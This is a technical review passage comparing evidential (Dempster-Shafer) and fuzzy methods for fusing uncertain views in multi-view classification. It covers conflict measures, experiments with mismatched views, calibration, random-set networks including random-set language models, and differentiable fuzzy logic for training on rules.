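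In an example with three classes, the first view has memberships of 0.9, 0 and 0, which give credibilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.29. The second view has its 0.9 in the second class instead. The method merges the views by taking a weighted average of their memberships, giving less weight to views that are uncertain or whose memberships point in a different direction from the others. These two views have the same uncertainty and the same degree of conflict, so each gets a weight of one half, and the merged memberships are 0.45, 0.45 and 0. The credibilities become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.275, and the uncertainty rises to 0.95.

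| Measure of uncertainty | One view | Two views that agree | Two views that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, u | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dempster's rule, entropy of the class probabilities | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The fuzzy method's uncertainty rises sharply when the views contradict each other but does not fall when they agree, because averaging two identical views gives the same view. Its single uncertainty value also does not distinguish conflict from ignorance. A view with memberships of 0 for every class has an uncertainty of 1, nearly the same as that of the two confident views that conflict.

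### Experiments with mismatched views

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, with ten random seeds for each result. They count 15 rival methods and list results for 13. To create conflict, they altered all but two of an object's views so that these no longer matched its label, and they did this to 0, 20, 40 or 60% of the objects in both the training and the test data. On handwritten digits the accuracy changed as follows:

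| Method | Approach | No conflict added | 60% of objects altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues (2026) | fuzzy | 99.1% | 92.3% | 6.8 |
| FUML (2025), its predecessor | fuzzy | 99.2% | 89.1% | 10.1 |
| DCP-CV (2022) | gives no uncertainty | 98.8% | 85.9% | 12.9 |
| SAEML (2025) | evidential | 98.9% | 84.6% | 14.3 |
| TUNED (2025) | evidential | 98.3% | 82.3% | 16.0 |
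| ECML (2024) | evidential, designed for conflict | 98.7% | 78.6% | 20.2 |

With 60% of the objects altered, the new method had the highest accuracy on all eight datasets. On three of them, its lead over the runner-up was about half a point or less, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. Without added conflict, its predecessor did slightly better on some datasets.

The methods differed more in their uncertainty estimates than in their accuracies. Duan and colleagues set a threshold that 95% of the unaltered objects passed, then counted how many altered objects also passed. With an uninformative measure, about 95% of them would. On the digits, 85% and 87% of the altered objects passed under the two evidential methods in this test, 52% under the 2025 fuzzy method and 22% under the new one. On aerial photographs of land use, 94% passed under the evidential methods and 57% under the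 new method. The evidential uncertainty was little better than chance at detecting mismatched views, as the worked example would suggest.

These results don't show that fuzzy logic handles conflict better than Dempster-Shafer theory, partly because of how the new method is trained. It first trains a network until it overfits, then raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and records each view's error. Networks tend to learn correct examples before they memorise wrong ones, so views that don't match their labels usually have larger errors. The method uses these errors to separate clean views from suspect ones, then retrains from scratch with less weight on the suspect views.

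The overfitting and cycling stages don't depend on fuzzy sets, and an evidential network could use them too. Without these stages, the new method scored within 0.7 points of the 2025 version on all four datasets tested when 40% of the objects were altered. The extra training therefore probably explains most of the new method's lead over the 2025 version. It can't explain why the 2025 version did better than the evidential methods, because that version doesn't use it.

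The other reason is that the method merges the views by weighted averaging, which is neither a t-norm nor specific to fuzzy logic. The minimum of the two clashing views would be 0 for every class. Dubois and Prade's adaptive rule would switch to the maximum and give the three classes 0.9, 0.9 and 0, with an uncertainty of 0.76. Averaging raises the credibility of the third class from 0.05 to 0.275, although both views ruled it out. In Duan and colleagues' tests, a plain average scored within about a point of their weighted one.

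A rival team, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported mixed results for the 2025 fuzzy method in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*. They first compared it with evidential methods on data without mismatched views. It tied for best among the existing trusted methods on the digits but did much worse than most of them on a set of web pages. They then multiplied each view's test data by a random factor to simulate a sensor losing sensitivity. The fuzzy method's accuracy on land use fell from 77% to 45% in one trial and 42% in another, while that of a 2024 evidential method fell from 66% to 58% and 55%.

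### Repairs to the evidential method

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, changed the combination rule. Their program reads brain waves and eye movements and assigns each 30-second window to one of five stages: awake, REM sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). They measure the conflict between two opinions by C, which is 0 when both put all their belief on the same class and 1 when they have no class in common. The fused uncertainty is

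C × 2uu′ / (u + u′) + (1 − C) × uu′

For the two conflicting views, C is 1 and the uncertainty stays at 0.1. The uncertainty rises above the first view's value only if the contradicting view is less certain than the first. When the views agree, the uncertainty falls to 0.01, as under Dempster's rule.

On four collections of sleep recordings, this rule was 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than averaging. On one of the collections, Tian and colleagues replaced it with the rule of the 2024 method ECML, and accuracy fell from 88.9% to 88.4%. The conflict was highest when a sleeper was moving from one stage to the next, because a window of the recording at that point can contain signs of both. Part of the measured conflict is therefore vagueness, since the window is partly N2 and partly N3.

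Like κ, C can be high even when sources are compatible. The eye-movement networks can recognise non-REM sleep but not its depth, so the method splits their evidence equally among N1, N2 and N3. Suppose an eye-movement network has a belief of 0.9 in non-REM sleep, which becomes 0.3 for each depth, and a brain-wave network has a belief of 0.9 in N2. The two are compatible, yet C is 0.67. If each network has an uncertainty of 0.1, the fused belief in N2 drops to 0.62. It would have stayed at 0.9 if the method had put a mass of 0.9 on the set {N1, N2, N3} and used Dempster's rule. But the method can't put mass on a group of classes, which is what mass functions were originally for.

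Another fix is to keep Dempster's rule and report the conflict separately. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, combine signals such as speech and text, which can disagree, as when a sarcastic remark has cheerful words and an angry tone. They train their networks on the conflict as well as the labels, and use it to select cases for a person to check. Checking the 20% of cases with the most conflict caught 80% of the errors. For the two clashing views above, the conflict κ would be 0.81, even though the fused uncertainty is only 0.05. κ can also be high when two views are undecided among the same classes, but those cases are worth checking too.

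Another difficulty is that sources can share evidence. Kang and colleagues use one network to analyze an image's content and another to analyze traces of manipulation. To try to keep these sources distinct, they give the second network only features that are orthogonal to those of the first, meaning that their dot product is zero. But both sets of features come from the same image through the same encoder, so heavy compression could cause errors in both networks at once.

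Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, measured how much accuracy falls when copies of existing views are added. The copies contain no new information, so an ideal method would ignore them. With four copies added, the accuracy of four competing methods fell by 7.5, 9.7, 33.0 and 35.7 points on average over four datasets, and that of their own method fell by 3.4 points. Averaging is also affected, because a copied view is counted more than once. In a small simulation with averaged outputs, two extra copies raised confidence in the class they could recognise by 5.6 points, while accuracy on that class fell slightly.

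Their remedy is a version of Shafer's discounting. The more similar two networks' evidence for an object is, the more of the belief moves to the frame before they share it. Suppose two of three networks give identical evidence and the third contradicts them. At this stage, the two matching networks discount each other's evidence completely, while each keeps half of the third's. Like the cautious rule, this step treats independent agreement as if it were shared evidence. Another network then learns how much weight to give each opinion, which may correct some of these errors.

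### Does the evidence measure anything?

Comparing u across views assumes that one unit of evidence means the same thing in every network. Zhang and colleagues show that training doesn't ensure this. Multiplying a network's evidence by a constant changes u but keeps the ratios of evidence between classes the same. Evidence of 6, 3 and 0 gives an uncertainty of 0.25, while evidence of 60, 30 and 0 gives 0.03. In a small experiment, changing one network's depth changed its uncertainty for the same input. Dempster's rule would give more weight to the network with the larger numbers, even if it was no better.

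The training loss explains why the scale is arbitrary. Tian and colleagues use a common version. For an example with three classes and all the evidence e on the correct one, it comes to

1/(e + 1) + 1/(e + 2)

This loss is 0.070 at e = 27 and 0.007 at e = 270, and it always falls as evidence for the correct class grows. An additional term penalises evidence for wrong classes, but nothing sets the right amount for the correct class. The amount of evidence therefore depends on training time and network design as well as on the content of the view.

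Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the loss functions proposed for networks of this type, which output distributions over probabilities, do not reward them for representing their own ignorance faithfully. A u of 0.1 is therefore a poor measure of how much the network doesn't know.

Results on calibration, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, fit this objection. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECML classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly, but its confidence, taken as 1 − u, was off by 60 points on average. At that accuracy it could be overconfident by at most 3 points, so it must have been far underconfident. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAEML's confidence was off by 1 point on the same digits and by 35 points on photographs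 of scenes.

Zhang and colleagues responded by replacing the weights chosen by the individual networks with weights from a separate network that uses all the views together. The fused evidence is the weighted average. This was 0.9 points more accurate than the best of three variants that weighted each view by its own uncertainty, two of which first tried to put the uncertainties on a common scale. Wang and colleagues also finish with a learned weighted average of evidence. Both methods keep the evidential outputs but merge them by weighted averaging instead of Dempster's rule.

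### Networks that put mass on sets of classes

Evidential networks put mass only on single classes and the whole frame. A random-set network can also put mass on groups of classes, such as "cat or dog", so it can use more of Dempster-Shafer theory. Ten classes have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, so designers choose a small number of them beforehand. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, groups similar classes by clustering. In one test, she rotated a handwritten 3, and the network's uncertainty stayed low up to 30 degrees either way and rose beyond that.

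Zuo and colleagues use such networks to combine views. In their example, a text fits "neutral" or "fear", and a photograph of the speaker fits "surprise" or "fear". Each network can put its mass on a pair of emotions, and "fear" is the only emotion in both pairs. For each view, they choose pairs of classes that overlap in the training data. They then merge the views' masses by the full Dempster's rule and convert the result to pignistic probabilities. On simulated data in which each view confused a different pair out of three classes, the method was 95.2% accurate, compared with 91.0% and 90.1% for two evidential methods. On eight real datasets, its accuracy averaged 90.9%, compared with 86.2% for the best rival.

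But the sets of classes contributed little to that lead on real data. When Zuo and colleagues allowed mass on single classes only, accuracy on the four datasets they checked fell by just 0.2 to 0.5 points. With this restriction, Dempster's rule gives the same result as Bayes's theorem with equal priors. That version still clearly beat every rival on two of the four datasets and roughly matched the best on the other two. Replacing Dempster's rule with an average reduced accuracy more, by 1.4 points. The networks also put no mass on the whole frame, so the method treats them as fully reliable and can still produce Zadeh's paradox when two networks rule out each other's top class.

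Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models, which write by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). When an ordinary model gives "baseball" and "basketball" equal probability as the sport Joe plays, it may lack information about Joe, or both words may be good endings to the sentence. A belief function can separate the two cases by putting all the mass on the pair in the first case and half on each word in the second. Mubashar and colleagues added 8,000 groups of similar tokens to the vocabulary of each of three small models released in 2023, then retrained the models. Two of the original vocabularies had 32,000 tokens and one had 51,200.

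On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. On a second, free-text task, the answers became slightly more similar to the correct ones. Mubashar and colleagues then swapped in the wrong question or the wrong answer options. The gap between the belief and plausibility of Llama 2's chosen tokens grew from 0.13 to 0.28 on the free-text task, but only from 0.00 to 0.02 on the multiple-choice questions. The ordinary model's entropy also rose on both tasks. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty.

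The training target may explain why the gap is so small. For each group, the model learns to output 1 if the group contains the token that actually came next and 0 if it doesn't. The output that minimises the loss is the probability that the next token is in the group, or, for a single token, that token's probability. A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, so a perfectly trained model would give each group exactly the total belief of its members, leaving no mass on the group itself. It would then represent "baseball or basketball" in the same way whether it lacked evidence or had evidence that both were good endings. Groups receive mass only when the outputs differ from these probabilities. That may happen more often with unfamiliar input, which would make the mass useful as a warning, but the model hasn't learned to express ignorance.

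### Training on fuzzy rules

Researchers also use fuzzy logic to teach a network rules, not just to combine its outputs, an approach called differentiable fuzzy logic. Suppose a network examines pictures of pumps and rates "the seal has failed" at 0.7 and "the pump is leaking" at 0.4, and an engineer knows that a pump with a failed seal always leaks. Fuzzy connectives turn this rule into a number that varies smoothly with the two ratings. The training program can then adjust the network to raise that number, even for unlabelled pictures.

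The choice of connective affects what the network learns. The rule, written as "not (failed and not leaking)", is true to degree 0.4 with the minimum, 0.58 with the product and 0.7 with the third t-norm, max(0, x + y − 1). With the minimum, the result depends only on the rating for "leaking", so training raises only that rating. With the product, training raises "leaking" and lowers "failed" by nearly equal amounts, so the network may satisfy the rule by no longer recognising failed seals.

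The t-norms also differ when they join many rules. Suppose the network satisfies each of ten rules to degree 0.85. With the minimum, training improves only the worst rule at any time. The third t-norm gives 0 and stays at 0 after small improvements, so the network learns nothing. The product gives 0.20, and training improves all ten rules together.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2022) compared a large collection of fuzzy logic connectives in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* and found many of the best-known ones highly unsuitable for training. Rules helped networks learn when only some examples had labels, but the largest gains came from combining connectives in ways that no longer obey the usual laws of logic.

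The network's 0.7 for a failed seal is a degree of belief, but these rules treat it as a degree of truth. For example, the rule "the seal has failed or it has not" contains no information about the pump, but with the product's "or", a rating of 0.6 makes it true only to degree 0.76. Training can raise that figure by pushing the rating towards 1, or towards 0 if it starts at 0.4, so the rule makes the network more certain without adding any information. The third t-norm's "or", min(1, x + y), avoids this because it always gives 1 here, but its "and" stopped the network from learning ten rules at once.
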